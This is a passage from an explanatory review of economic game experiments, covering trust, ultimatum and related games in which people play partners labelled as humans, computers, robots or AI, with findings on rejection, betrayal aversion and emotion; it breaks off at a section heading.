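# Economic game experiments on trusting partners believed to be machines

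## The games, and how a partner is presented as a machine

Economic games are simple situations with fixed rules in which two or more people make choices that determine how much real money each of them receives. Experimenters usually keep the players anonymous, explain the payoffs in advance and pay the players at the end. Economists call choices made for real money incentivised. For more than fifty years, some experimenters have replaced one or more of the players with a computer. In *The Behavioral Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, the economist March (2019) reviewed 90 such studies and concluded that people act more selfishly, and closer to what textbook theory predicts, when computers are among the players. Most of the experimenters used a computer because it plays exactly as programmed, which makes the human player's behaviour easier to interpret. Few of them wanted to learn how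 people treat machines.

Newer experiments study how people respond to the machine itself. The experimenter tells some participants that their partner is a person and others that it is a computer, robot, algorithm or AI, then compares how the two groups behave. The partner label is the word or picture used to identify the partner. A machine partner is any partner labeled as a machine, whatever actually makes its choices. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, raise the possibility that people expect an artificial partner to cooperate but feel less obliged to cooperate in return. Testing this requires games in which relying on a partner and repaying one are separate acts.

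### The investment game

In the trust game, one player decides how much to trust and the other decides how much to repay. Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe introduced it in 1995 as the "investment game", and *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, part of EconPort's online handbook of experimental economics, describes their experiment. Two strangers each receive $10. The trustor sends any part of that $10, an amount x, to the trustee, and the experimenter triples it. The trustee, now holding $10 plus 3x, chooses an amount y to send back, and the game ends. Nobody could link a decision to a person and each pair played only once, so trustors could not rely on reputation, a contract or the threat of punishment.

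The trustor finishes with 10 − x + y and the trustee with 10 + 3x − y. Economists solve a game like this by backward induction, starting from the last move. Each dollar returned costs the trustee a dollar and earns nothing in return, so a trustee who cares only about money sets y to zero, whatever x was. A trustor who foresees this expects to finish with 10 − x and does best by sending nothing, which leaves both with $10. If the trustor had sent everything, the pair would have had $40, and any return from $10 to $30 would have left neither worse off than at the start.

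Let r be the share of the tripled money that the trustee returns, so that y = 3rx. The trustor finishes with 10 + (3r − 1)x dollars, which is more than $10 only if r is above one third. For example, a trustor who sends $6 gives the trustee $18 and needs more than $6 back to make a profit. If the experimenter only doubles the transfer, the break-even share rises to one half. Because the trustor's final amount is linear in x, someone who cares only about expected money and expects the same r at every x should send everything or nothing.

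In Berg and colleagues' experiment, 30 of the 32 trustors sent something, and five sent the full $10. The average was $5.16. Among the 28 trustees whose partner had sent more than $1, 12 returned a dollar or nothing, and another 12 returned more than their partner had sent. Trustors lost about 50 cents on average, because trustees returned about 30% of what they received, slightly less than trustors needed to break even. Berg and colleagues then gave a report of these results to 28 new pairs. These trustors sent only 20 cents more on average, but they came out $1.10 ahead because trustees returned more, though the statistical evidence for that increase is weak.

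Later replications gave similar results. Johnson and Mislin, in *Cultures of Kindness*, collected 84 of them from 29 countries, with 11,913 players. According to figures that Kovacs, Dunaiski and colleagues (2024) quote from that meta-analysis in *The determinants of trust*, trustors sent an average of 50% of their endowment and trustees returned 37% of what they could return. At that rate, a trustor whose money is tripled gains about 11 cents per dollar sent. Mean sending in individual replications ranged from 31% to 76% of the endowment. Ashraf et al. (2006), in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness*, cite an earlier survey in which trustors roughly broke even.

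Replacing a human partner with a machine removes some motives for sending money and leaves others, so it matters why people send it. Willingness to take risks explains little. *The evolution of trust and trustworthiness* (2020) notes that many people who trust would refuse an equivalent lottery. In *Trust versus Rationality*, Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer measured the gap using an all-or-nothing version of the game. A participant keeps $5 or hands it to a partner, for whom it becomes $20, and the partner either keeps it all or gives $10 back. Participants in two studies put the chance of getting money back at 45% and 59%, yet wanted odds of at least 62% and 75% before they would gamble $5 on a lottery with the same prize. Based on those answers, only 30% should have trusted their partner, but 64% and 56% did. Dunning and colleagues think people feel they *ought* to trust, because withholding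 the money would insult the partner's character.

Trustors may also send money out of plain generosity. Kovacs and colleagues had 7,236 people in six rich countries play several games, and the best predictor of how much someone sent as trustor was how much they gave away in a game with no possible return. Dunning and colleagues cite smaller studies that found no such correlation. The large representative samples probably deserve more weight on this point, but the correlation accounts for only 13% of the variation, so felt obligation could also matter a good deal. Drucker, Horn and colleagues (2026), in *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity*, compared trustees whose partner had chosen to send money with trustees who received it automatically. The second group did not return significantly less, so some of what looks like repayment may be ordinary sharing.

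### The other games

In the dictator game, one player, the dictator, receives a sum such as $10 and chooses how much of it to give to a second player, who makes no decision and so cannot return anything. A selfish dictator gives nothing, but according to *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017), most participants give either half or nothing.

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a split of $10, perhaps $8 for the proposer and $2 for the responder. If the responder accepts, both receive those amounts, and if the responder refuses, both get nothing. A selfish responder would accept any positive sum, so a selfish proposer would, by backward induction, offer the smallest one. A responder who refuses gives up $2 to stop the proposer getting $8, and might do so out of dislike for unequal shares (inequality aversion) or anger at the proposer.

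In the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, two players choose at the same time, without knowing each other's choice. Cooperating in either game means making the choice that leaves both players better off if both make it, but it risks leaving a player with nothing if the other does not cooperate.

| You / your partner | Prisoner's dilemma: you, partner | Stag hunt: you, partner |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate / cooperate | $10, $10 | $10, $10 |
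| Cooperate / defect | $0, $15 | $0, $6 |
| Defect / cooperate | $15, $0 | $6, $0 |
| Defect / defect | $5, $5 | $6, $6 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns you $5 more whatever your partner does, so two selfish players end up with $5 each when they could have had $10. In the stag hunt, you earn more by cooperating if you are sure that your partner will too, so the only reason to take the safe $6 is doubt. Cooperating pays more on average when the chance that your partner will cooperate is above 60%. This difference between the games is useful for studying how people treat machines, because defecting on a partner you expect to cooperate takes advantage of that partner in the prisoner's dilemma but only loses you $4 in the stag hunt.

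When two players play several rounds of the prisoner's dilemma together, each can respond to a defection by defecting in a later round. Cooperating can then benefit a player if future rounds matter enough. Games with a single round (one-shot games) remove this reason to cooperate.

The public goods game extends the same conflict to a group. In the version that *BehaviorBench* (2026) uses to test AI models on behavioural-science tasks, four players each get $20 and decide how much to put into a common project, and every player receives half of the total contributed. Each dollar contributed costs the contributor 50 cents net but pays the group $2 in total. If all four give everything, each ends with $40. If one gives nothing and the others give everything, that player ends with $50 and the other three with $30 each. If nobody gives, everyone keeps $20.

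People can behave quite differently in two games with the same payoffs, so these games are not interchangeable measures of how nice people are. Dunning and colleagues gave the same students a trust game and a simultaneous game modelled on the prisoner's dilemma, with matching payoffs of $0, $5, $10 and $15. (The second game was not a true dilemma, because the safe option paid $5 whatever the partner did.) In two studies, 63% and 56% of students trusted their partner in the trust game, while 31% and 36% cooperated in the simultaneous game. Students expected somewhat better behaviour from partners in the trust game, but the difference was too small to explain the gap. When other people read the two sets of instructions, the trust game reminded them of favours and birthday presents, and the simultaneous game reminded them of poker and chess. If presentation can change behaviour this much, results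 about machine partners in one game may well not hold in another.

### Ways to build a machine partner

The simplest substitute for a human decision is a random device. Dunning and colleagues ran a version of their trust game in which the partner had to flip a coin to decide whether to return the money. Trust fell from 67% to 44%, even though the coin slightly improved the participant's odds. A coin has no strategy, so it is a machine partner only in a very limited sense, but the result shows how much trust can change when nobody chooses whether to return the money.

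A program can instead replay what people did earlier. Schniter, Shields and Sznycer (2018), in *Trust in Humans and Robots*, built their robot trustee this way. When a participant sent it an amount, it drew at random from the returns human trustees had made to that amount in a previous session, and the instructions explained this. The robot was therefore about as generous and as erratic as people are. Replay suits one-shot games best. Over several rounds, replayed choices cannot respond to what the new participant does, and a participant who realizes this has no reason to build up goodwill.

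Many experimenters write a rule for the program to follow. The program may always make the move that theory prescribes, cooperate a set fraction of the time, or play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating at the start and then copying the partner's last move. March reports that in early prisoner's dilemma studies people cooperated more with programs that responded to them than with programs that cooperated at a fixed rate. Learning algorithms adjust their play as the game goes on. People often learn to beat them anyway, even with little information about how they work, although one oligopoly experiment in March's review found a simple imitation rule that human players could not beat.

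A language model can play without a rule written for the particular game. The experimenter describes the situation in words and takes the reply as the move. *BehaviorBench*, for instance, casts a model as a banker whose client's $50 has grown to $150 and asks for a single amount to pay back. Participants are now most likely to have used this kind of AI, but the experimenter loses some control because the strategy is not written in advance and may change with small differences in wording or model version.

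Finally, experimenters can tell participants that a live human's choices come from a machine, or that a program's choices come from a human. Yasseri and colleagues describe a repeated prisoner's dilemma by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2019) in which the experimenters did both, pairing participants with a human or a bot and telling them, truthfully or falsely, which it was. This design separates the effect of what a partner does from the effect of what participants think it is.

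### What has to stay the same

Johnson and Mislin (2011), in *Trust games*, expanded their collection to 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants, and the paper's highlights include the finding that people send less when the counterpart is simulated. This finding alone cannot show that people trust machines less, because the studies with simulated counterparts may also have differed from the rest in how the counterpart behaved, what participants knew or expected of it, where its money went, or something about the laboratories that chose to simulate.

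The partner's actual behaviour is the easiest of these to control. It cannot affect the amount sent in a one-shot trust game, because the trustor decides before seeing any return, but in a repeated game it affects all play after the first round. People will play differently with a program that forgives defection than with a human who doesn't, and the label may have nothing to do with the difference.

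Expectations are harder to match than behaviour, because participants can predict different things of two partners that behave identically. A selfish trustor who thinks robots return nothing will send nothing. Telling people how the program works reduces this difference but can create another, since a partner with a disclosed strategy is more predictable than any stranger. March describes an asset-market experiment in which mispricing fell by half when a single human traded with computers and knew they followed the equilibrium strategy. Expectations can also favour the machine. In a prisoner's dilemma experiment by Andreoni and Miller (1993), people cooperated more when they had a 50% chance of meeting a tit-for-tat program than when all the players were human. Schniter and colleagues dealt with the problem by writing instructions that gave anyone who understood and believed them no reason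 to expect different returns from the robot than from a person. The alternative is to ask participants what they expect. Kovacs and colleagues asked how much participants would expect back after sending half of their endowment, and an experimenter could ask this both when the partner is labelled a human and when it is labelled a machine.

Human and machine partners also differ in who receives the money. A dollar sent to a human trustee gives that person three dollars. What a program keeps normally stays with the experimenter, so a generous participant has less reason to send it anything, even if they trust it completely. March points out that participants might feel generous towards the experimenter instead, a possibility the literature has mostly ignored. One remedy is to name a beneficiary, a person who receives the machine's earnings but makes no decisions.

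With all of this equal, any remaining difference is due to the belief that the partner is a machine. That belief has several parts, which may include the ideas that the partner has no intentions, cannot feel slighted or will not judge you. In the coin-flip experiment, a person still stood to receive the money and the odds were no worse, yet trust fell by a third. This suggests that, separately from risk and generosity, people respond to the partner having a choice and to what refusing to rely on that choice would imply about the partner.

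### Deception and doubt

Experimental economists refuse to label partners falsely, even though false labels seem the cleanest way to vary only what participants believe about their partner. Niederle (2025), in *Experiments*, calls the ban on deception the one rule specific to the field, and it requires everything in the instructions to be true. Psychologists have been more relaxed about deception, at least historically, and Schniter and colleagues note that it is common in research on humans and robots.

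The rule exists because participants who distrust the instructions may act erratically, which adds noise, or may respond to a different game from the one described. Niederle gives the example of an ultimatum game in which the proposer suspects that the responder is a confederate, someone working for the experimenter, who will accept any offer. That proposer is in effect playing a dictator game, and the resulting low offer would look like greed in the data.

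Doubt about the label is especially damaging when a study is testing the label's effect. Suppose people cooperate 60% of the time with partners they think are human and 40% with partners they think are machines. If a quarter of each group believes the opposite of what the label says, the experimenter will observe 55% and 45%, a difference of 10 points instead of 20. A finding of "no difference" from such a study could mean that people treat machines like humans, or that they didn't believe the label. Asking participants afterwards whether they believed it helps somewhat, but dropping the doubters can make the two groups less comparable, because people who suspect a bot behind a human label may differ from people who suspect a human behind a machine label.

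Suspecting that a machine is present can change behaviour even when none is. March describes an experiment by Farjam and Kirchkamp (2018) with two markets made up entirely of humans. Traders in one market knew this, while traders in the other knew only that computers might be taking part, and the uncertain group produced smaller price bubbles. This design satisfies Niederle's rule, which forbids false statements but allows an experimenter to leave things unsaid. The rule also permits telling each participant a true probability of facing a program, but it excludes the half of Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues' crossed design in which humans were presented as bots and bots as humans.

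## Unfair ultimatum offers from a computer

A responder may refuse $2 out of $10 because they dislike unequal shares or because they are angry at a greedy proposer, so researchers cannot separate the two motives with an ordinary ultimatum game. Having a computer make the offer removes the greedy proposer, but it can help separate the motives only if somebody still receives the money that a human proposer would have kept.

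In Blount's *When social outcomes aren't fair* (1995), a computer generated some of the offers at random, but another participant still stood to get the rest of the money. Responders accepted unequal offers more often when the computer had generated them than when another participant had chosen them.

### Rejections and brain activity

The best-known comparison comes from *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game* (Sanfey et al., 2003). Its 19 participants first met ten people who would supposedly be their partners, then played as responders in a brain scanner. Each participant played one round with each person and ten with a computer, in random order. Before each offer, they saw either the person's name and photograph or a picture of a computer. In each round, the partner proposed a split of $10. The people and the computer made the same ten offers: five of $5,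 one of $3, two of $2 and two of $1. The experimenters had fixed the "human" offers in advance, but no participant voiced suspicion afterwards.

Participants accepted every $5 offer. When offers seemed to come from people, they rejected 47% of the $2 offers and 61% of the $1 offers. Sanfey and colleagues show the rejection rates for the computer's offers only in a chart, but their test statistics fit 6 and 13 rejections out of 38, or about 16% and 34%. The gap is large but less certain than the reported p-values (0.003 and 0.02) suggest, because the test treated the 38 responses as independent even though each participant supplied two of them. Participants also played the computer ten times, whereas they had met each human partner in person and played them only once.

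Brain scans showed that unfair offers from people raised activity in the anterior insula more than the same offers from the computer did. This region is also active during pain, disgust and anger. Its activity was higher for $1 offers than for $2 offers. Participants with a stronger insula response rejected more unfair offers, and the right insula was more active before a rejection than before an acceptance. Unfair offers also activated the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which helps people keep a goal in mind, but activity there did not predict how often a participant accepted. Sanfey and colleagues interpret these results as a conflict between resenting the offer and wanting the money.

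That interpretation is plausible, but the insula also responds to hunger, thirst and general arousal, so its activity doesn't identify a particular emotion. Several of the tests linking it to rejection were one-tailed and only just significant. Even if the response was anger, the images can't show whether participants were angry at another person's greed or at the prospect of that person becoming richer than them, because a computer partner removes both.

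Skin conductance, which rises when people sweat, showed a similar pattern in a 2006 experiment with 30 undergraduates as responders. It was higher for unfair offers than for fair ones and was associated with rejecting unfair offers, but only when the offers came from people. Like insula activity, it indicates arousal but not which emotion is involved.

Results are less consistent when the machine has a body. *Reciprocity in Human-Robot Interaction* (Sandoval, Brandstetter and colleagues, 2016) reports that when participants played a shortened ultimatum game with a robot and with a human, most were fairer to the human. However, children aged five and six behaved very similarly when playing with another child and with a humanoid robot, even though they recognised that the robot was a different kind of thing. The adult result fits the idea that people care less about being fair to machines,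 but it is only indirect evidence about whether they reject unfair offers from them, since being fair to a partner is different from punishing an unfair one.

### Unequal outcomes or unfair intentions

In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a formula for the dislike of inequality. A player who ends up behind values the outcome at

own money − a × (other player's money − own money),

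where a is the weight the player puts on being behind. (A second weight covers being ahead, which doesn't matter for low offers.) Accepting $2 from a proposer who keeps $8 is therefore worth 2 − 6a. Rejecting leaves both players with nothing and is worth 0, so the responder rejects if a is above one third.

The responder rejects an offer of s dollars, where s is below 5, if a is above s / (10 − 2s). This threshold is one eighth for $1, one third for $2, three quarters for $3 and 2 for $4, which explains why rejections become rarer as offers improve. If inequality were the only reason for rejection, Sanfey and colleagues' results for human offers would mean that about 47% of responses came from people with a above one third and 61% from people with a above one eighth.

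Now suppose the $2 offer comes from a computer and nobody receives the other $8. The responder isn't behind anyone, so accepting is worth $2 however large a is. Someone who cares only about outcomes will reject the $2 offer from a person but accept it from a computer, and so will someone who cares only about intentions. The table shows what each would do, with the dislike of inequality set at a = 0.5.

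| Who or what makes the $2 offer | Who gets the other $8 | Responder who dislikes being behind | Responder who punishes greed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | That person | Rejects (accepting is worth −1) | Rejects |
| A random draw | Another participant | Rejects (accepting is worth −1) | Accepts |
| A computer | Nobody | Accepts (accepting is worth 2) | Accepts |

Sanfey and colleagues do not report who, if anyone, received the computer's share. If nobody did, their experiment compares the top and bottom rows, and the higher acceptance of computer offers is not evidence that intentions matter. Blount compared the top two rows, where the explanations predict different results. Responders there became more willing to accept, which final payoffs alone cannot explain.

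Blount's result is still consistent with a dislike of inequality if responders also consider how an offer was made. A random draw gives both players a chance at the larger share, so a responder might regard the procedure as equal even when the result isn't. Bolton, Brandts and Ockenfels found in 2005 that people accepted lotteries that were fair on average about as readily as a fair split, even though the lotteries produced unequal outcomes. People may therefore accept low offers from a computer partly because they approve of a fair draw, and that approval wouldn't extend to a program designed to keep as much as it can.

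Experiments with only human players give clearer evidence that responders care about the proposer's intentions. Responders reject the same split at different rates depending on which other offers the proposer could have made, including whether an equal split was available. A responder who cared only about the two final amounts would ignore these alternatives.

In the impunity game, a responder who rejects an offer gets nothing, but the proposer still keeps the rest. Rejecting $2 therefore leaves the responder $8 behind instead of $6. Nobody with Fehr and Schmidt's preferences would do this, because rejecting is worth −8a, which is always less than the 2 − 6a from accepting. Yet in *Neural correlates of the rejection of unfair offers in the impunity game*, 15 participants rejected about 45% of unfair offers. These rejections did not punish the proposer financially either, so some people seem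 to reject an offer simply to express what they think of it.

Something similar may explain why responders reject a computer's offers. Sanfey and colleagues' participants turned down about a third of the computer's $1 offers. If the computer's money went to nobody, both explanations in the table predict that they would have accepted every offer. They may have carried over a habit from the human rounds, which were mixed in with the computer rounds, or responded to the computer as if it were a person. Or they may have found $1 out of $10 insulting whoever proposed it, and given up the dollar to refuse it.

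### Offers from newer AI systems

Borthakur, Diep and Plaks (2025), in *Inequity Aversion Toward AI Counterparts*, found the opposite of Sanfey and colleagues. Over 21 rounds, participants were more likely to reject offers that gave them the smaller share when the partner was an AI than when it was a human, and they reported more negative emotions after the AI's unfair offers. They were less likely to reject offers that gave them the larger share when the partner was an AI.

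The number of rounds may matter here. Participants can reject an offer to try to get a better one next time, especially if they think AI systems learn from feedback. In another ultimatum game, people who knew that their choices would train an AI accepted fewer unfair offers, even when they would never encounter that AI again. A participant with this motive could reject more offers from a machine than from a person without being angrier at the machine. Repetition is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because experiments in which ChatGPT decided for a human player also found more rejection. By contrast, Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues (2024) found in *Ultimatum bargaining* that people generally treated human and algorithmic opponents alike.

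*Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) tested a current language model, GPT-5.4, with 78 participants at the University of Osaka. Two players divided 100 points, worth 40 yen each if the experimenters drew that round for payment. A responder who rejected the opening offer could make a counteroffer, and a proposer who rejected the counteroffer made a final offer. The responder's points kept only 40% of their original value in the second stage and 16% in the third. In the main human-AI condition, participants knew that the AI's points would not affect anyone's pay.

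Responders accepted 85% of opening offers below 50 points from humans and 86% from the AI. The rate for the AI rose to 98% when its earnings could determine a participant's pay. Nearly all the AI's offers were for 40 points, which few people would reject from anybody. In a one-shot game, accepting 40 points from a person is worth 40 − 20a under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, where a is the responder's aversion to earning less than the other player, so only someone with a above 2 would refuse. We can therefore infer little from the similar rates about how people would respond to an AI that offered 10 or 20.

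A responder who rejected 40 points and then demanded all 100 would have received only 40 after the delay, so rejecting the offer could not earn them more. Participants still rejected 18 of the AI's opening offers, and all 18 then made counteroffers that would have given them less than they had refused. The same was true of 11 of the 15 rejections of human offers. Everyone had passed a quiz on the rules, although some may still have misjudged how many points they would lose by waiting. If they hadn't, those who rejected the AI's offers were giving up points to refuse a partner whose earnings went to nobody, much as Sanfey and colleagues' participants may have done two decades earlier.

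### What people consider appropriate

People might also reject a machine's offers more often because they hold machines to different standards. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, tested this with 2,658 people in representative samples from Britain and the United States. Participants rated how socially appropriate each possible move in the games would be, from "very socially inappropriate" (−1) to "very socially appropriate" (1), without playing the games themselves. They could earn a bonus by choosing the most common answer. The bonus rewards people for reporting what they think others believe, so the method measures a shared norm better than it measures private opinion.

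In the British experiment, 1,153 people judged ways of splitting £10 in a dictator game. Half judged a human dictator, and the rest judged a language model to which a human had delegated the choice. Both groups rated an equal split the most appropriate, but the group judging the language model gave it a rating about 0.2 points lower. That group also gave lower ratings to every other split that left the recipient with £7 or less, so ratings were lower for eight of the eleven possible splits in total.

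Niszczota and Antoniou conclude that people particularly dislike ungenerous machines, but the wording of their instructions suggests that participants may instead have disliked wasting money on a machine. Although a human had delegated the task, the instructions described the language model itself as receiving the £10 and keeping whatever it didn't give away. A participant who took this literally would see an even split as giving £5 to a program with no use for it, and might well prefer that the person got more. Nearly twice as many participants gave their highest rating to handing over the full £10 when the dictator was a language model, which fits a dislike of waste at least as well as a stricter standard of fairness.

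The American experiment dealt with this better. Its 1,505 participants rated how appropriate it would be to *reject* each possible offer in an ultimatum game, and the list of choices stated what the human behind the language model would earn. Participants thought it no more appropriate to reject an offer of $5 or less from a language model than from a human. They considered rejection more appropriate for a language model's offer only when the offer was $6 to $10, perhaps because it gave away too much of the user's money. The main finding, that people consider it more appropriate to reject offers from machines, therefore comes entirely from generous offers. Participants still considered rejecting those offers inappropriate. Their average rating for rejecting $8 was about −0.56 when a human offered it and −0.41 when a language model did.

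These norms don't explain why Borthakur and colleagues' participants rejected more low offers from an AI, or why Sanfey and colleagues' participants rejected fewer from a computer. People's choices can differ from their norms, and neither experiment described the machine as acting for someone. When a person has chosen to let a machine make the offer and will receive the proposer's share, accepting a low offer leaves the responder with less than that person, whom the responder can also blame for the offer. It therefore makes sense that people judge rejecting such an offer as they would judge rejecting a human's. In a third version of the American experiment, the language model decided on someone's behalf whether to reject a human's offer, and participants considered its rejections about as appropriate as a human's.

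## Investing money with a robot trustee

Unlike an ultimatum responder, a trustor has to act before knowing what the partner will do. Economists used computers as trustees well before they became interested in robots, because they wanted to know whether trustors were trusting somebody or just gambling. Sending $6 to a stranger is risky, and a person who likes risk might do it regardless of how much they trust strangers. When a computer picks the returns at random, the risk remains but nobody can betray the trustor. If trustors behave differently with a computer when the odds are the same, they must care about something besides the odds.

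### The cost of betrayal

In *Trust, risk and betrayal*, Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004) offered students in the Boston area a choice between a safe $10 and an option that paid either $15 or $8. For 31 participants, a human trustee decided the outcome, and could either give both players $15 or take $22 and leave the participant with $8. For another 29, a draw of marbles from an urn decided the outcome, and a passive recipient got the trustee's share of $15 or $22. The remaining 25 faced the same draw with no recipient.

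The experimenters asked participants for the lowest probability of getting $15 at which they would take the chance, rather than simply whether they would take it. Participants took the chance if the actual probability was at least as high as their minimum, and otherwise received $10. Nobody could gain by misstating their minimum, since too high a figure might make them miss a chance they wanted and too low a figure might commit them to one they didn't. Someone who cares only about expected money should answer 2/7, or about 29%, because 15p + 8(1 − p) equals 10 at that probability.

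The average minimum was 37% for participants who gambled alone, 32% for those with a passive recipient, and 54% for those who faced a human trustee. The difference between the first two could easily be due to chance. Bohnet and Zeckhauser attribute the extra reluctance with a human trustee to betrayal aversion, meaning that people mind losing money more when somebody chooses to take it than when they lose it through bad luck.

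Their numbers imply a rough price for betrayal. Suppose it feels like losing a further b dollars, so that the bad outcome is worth 8 − b. A trustor who is otherwise neutral about risk is then indifferent when

15p + (8 − b)(1 − p) = 10, which gives b = (7p − 2) / (1 − p).

A minimum of 54% implies that b is about $3.90. The 32% that participants required from the urn when there was a recipient implies that b is only about 35 cents. Betrayal would therefore feel to a typical trustor like losing around $3.50 on top of the $2 they actually lose.

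Bohnet and Zeckhauser acknowledge that their data cannot show which part of the situation people disliked. Trustors may have disliked giving up control, judging a stranger's character, or owing a good outcome to another person's kindness. The question itself may also have affected their answers. The most common answer was 29% in both urn conditions, which suggests that many participants worked out the break-even point. In the trust game it was 75%, and some of those trustors may have been stating how honest people ought to be. Still, Bohnet, Greig and colleagues found in *Betrayal Aversion* that people in six countries, including Brazil, China and Oman, generally demanded better odds from a person than from chance.

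Dunning and colleagues found the reverse, since their participants accepted worse odds from a person than from a lottery. The results may conflict because their participants chose whether to trust one particular person, who might feel insulted by a refusal. Bohnet and Zeckhauser's trustors instead stated how many people in the room would have to be trustworthy, and a high number would not insult any particular person. Facing a person may therefore create both a fear of betrayal and a duty to trust, and the method may determine which one affects the results.

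### Investing with a computer at known odds

In *Distinguishing trust from risk*, Houser, Schunk and Winter (2010) compared human and computer trustees in the ordinary investment game. They gave each of 204 trustors at the University of Mannheim 10 units, worth €5 in total. The computer drew its returns from those in Berg and colleagues' original experiment, and in one of the computer conditions a passive person received whatever it kept. Trustors who had seen those earlier returns sent an average of 5.5 units to a human, 5.2 to a computer when no one received what it kept, and 5.0 when a person did.

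Another group faced a human without seeing the record. They sent only 4.4 units on average, mainly because 23% sent nothing, compared with 6% of those who had seen it. The drop has weak statistical support, but it suggests that some apparent distrust of strangers is discomfort with unknown odds. If an experimenter reveals the odds only for the machine, people could seem to trust machines more than they do.

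Trustors sent similar amounts on average to humans and computers, but those facing a human were more likely to send nothing or everything, while those facing a computer tended to send about half. Houser and colleagues' variance test compared the uninformed human condition with an informed computer condition, so information could explain part of this difference.

The researchers also measured each trustor's attitude to risk with a series of lottery choices. With the computer that had no recipient, risk-seeking trustors sent 5.9 units on average and risk-averse ones sent 4.7. With the computer that had a recipient, the averages were 6.5 and 4.4. There was no consistent pattern with human trustees, which is the paper's main evidence that trusting a person differs from taking a gamble. This evidence is suggestive at best, because simple correlations between risk attitudes and investment were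 close to zero in every condition. The pattern appeared only after the researchers sorted participants into three types, and one of the resulting groups had only six members.

### Biological evidence

*Oxytocin Increases Trust in Humans* (Kosfeld et al., 2005) looked for a biological difference between trusting and gambling. Some trustors received the hormone oxytocin and others a placebo. Those given oxytocin sent 17% more on average. According to Scientific American, 45% of them showed the highest possible level of trust, compared with 21% of the placebo group. The experimenters then replaced the human trustee with a random mechanism that reproduced the trustees' decisions, and oxytocin no longer had this effect. If it had simply made people more willing to take risks, they should have sent more in both cases.

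Researchers have disputed oxytocin's effect on trust for two decades. A newer experiment involving the University of Zurich found the effect only in men who were not very trusting to begin with. Even if the original effect is real, it shows that oxytocin changes how people treat a human trustee, which is little evidence about whether they normally trust humans more than machines. Houser and colleagues note that Kosfeld's trustors invested similar amounts in the trust and risk versions.

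McCabe and colleagues (2001) scanned people's brains while they played a trust game with humans and with an algorithm that chose according to fixed probabilities. According to the summary by de Melo, Carnevale and Gratch in *People's Biased Decisions to Trust and Cooperate with Agents that Express Emotions*, the medial prefrontal cortex was active with humans but not with the algorithm. This region helps people work out what others believe and want. People plausibly do less of this with an algorithm because it has no hidden motives to discover. The scans do not predict how much people will invest, because thinking harder about a partner could lead a trustor to send either more or less.

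Moretto, Sellitto and di Pellegrino (2013), in *Investment and repayment in a trust game after ventromedial prefrontal damage*, studied ten patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which helps people weigh social and emotional consequences. Two comparison groups of ten, one healthy and one with damage elsewhere in the brain, sent about €3.80 of an average €9 to humans and €4.70 to a computer. The patients sent about €5.80 to humans and €5.50 to the computer. Moretto and colleagues conclude that the injury removes the fear of betrayal.

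However, their computer also returned more on average than a typical person. It returned a random amount between nothing and the whole tripled sum, so trustors could expect €1.50 for each euro they sent, compared with about €1.11 from human trustees in past experiments. Even a trustor with no fear of betrayal would have good reason to send the computer more, and the patients may have failed to respond to its higher expected return.

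### A robot that repays like a person

Schniter and colleagues avoided this problem by having their robot, a computer program, copy the amounts that human trustees had returned. The experiment had 387 participants, mostly undergraduates, and kept the usual $10 endowment and tripling of the money sent. Of the trustors, 85 faced a human, 71 faced a robot whose earnings went to nobody, and 73 faced a robot whose earnings went to another participant, the beneficiary.

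| | Human trustee | Robot alone | Robot with a beneficiary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average investment | $6.01 | $6.11 | $6.18 |
| Sent nothing | 13% | 7% | 5% |
| Sent all $10 | 32% | 24% | 19% |
| Trustor's average final amount | $10.14 | $9.79 | $10.40 |

The average investments are almost identical, and Schniter and colleagues found no significant difference between them. But the averages are uncertain because individual investments varied widely, with standard deviations of about $3 to $3.60. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the robot alone and the human runs from about 95 cents less for the robot to $1.15 more. The experiment therefore makes it unlikely that people invest a fifth less with a robot, but a difference of a tenth in either direction would fit the data well. With groups of this size, the experiment had about an 80% chance of detecting a true difference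 of $1.50 and less than a 30% chance of detecting one of 75 cents.

People also made more extreme investments with human trustees than with robots, which the averages don't show. In the study by Schniter and colleagues, 45% of trustors with a human trustee sent either everything or nothing, compared with 28% of those with a robot. Schniter and colleagues tested the two choices separately and found no significant variation in either, but a simple test of the combined gap gives a p-value of about 0.01. Combining the categories after seeing the results would normally be a reason for caution, but Houser and colleagues had already reported the same pattern in Germany. We would expect this pattern if a human partner makes some people wary and others feel obliged to show complete trust, while a robot does neither.

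### Guilt, pride, gratitude and anger

After the game, participants rated how strongly they felt 20 emotions, on a scale from 1 to 5. Average ratings were similar across conditions, but the conditions differed in how closely trustors' emotions followed what had happened in the game. The correlations below measure this.

| Trustor's emotion | Stronger after | Human trustee | Robot alone | Robot with a beneficiary |
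|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt | Sending less | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.32 |
| Pride | Sending more | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Gratitude | A more profitable return | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| Anger | A bigger loss | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Contentment | Earning more | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| Frustration | Earning less | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.38 |

Trustors who sent little felt guilty if this cost a person money, even when a robot made the decisions, but not if no other person stood to gain. Pride followed a similar pattern, although the difference is small enough that it could be due to chance. Gratitude and anger depended more on who made the decision. They were less closely tied to the amount returned when a robot decided, whether or not another person stood to gain, than when a human did.

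The beneficiaries' ratings fit this account. Beneficiaries were about as grateful for a large investment as human trustees were. But the robot's returns barely affected their pride or guilt, while human trustees felt proud of generous returns and guilty about stingy ones.

Schniter and colleagues conclude that robots weaken social emotions and leave non-social ones, such as contentment and frustration, unchanged. The evidence for that distinction is mixed. Contentment was also less closely tied to earnings when the trustee was a robot, and this link weakened about as much as the link between gratitude and returns. For contentment, the difference between the human trustee and the robot alone narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). People may respond less strongly to any outcome a robot produces. Guilt is the clearest exception, because its link to investment disappeared when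 no one else could benefit.

### Why investment did not fall

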